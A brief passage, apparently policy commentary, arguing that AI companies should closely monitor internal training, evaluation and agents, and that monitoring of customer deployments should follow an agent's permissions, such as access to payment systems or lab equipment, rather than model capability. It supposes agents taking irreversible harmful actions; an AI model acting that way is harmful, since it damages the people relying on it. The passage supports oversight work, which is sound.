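The case for closely monitoring training, evaluation and agents used inside the company is convincing, because most of the serious incidents of 2026 happened there and the records usually contain few customer conversations. Staff still deserve to know what the company records about their work.

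When a company decides how closely to monitor a customer, the agent's permissions are a better guide than the model's capability. The company has little reason to read the conversation if the model can only draft text for its user. With access to a payment system or laboratory equipment, the same model can take actions that do irreversible harm, and the company should check those actions before they take effect.
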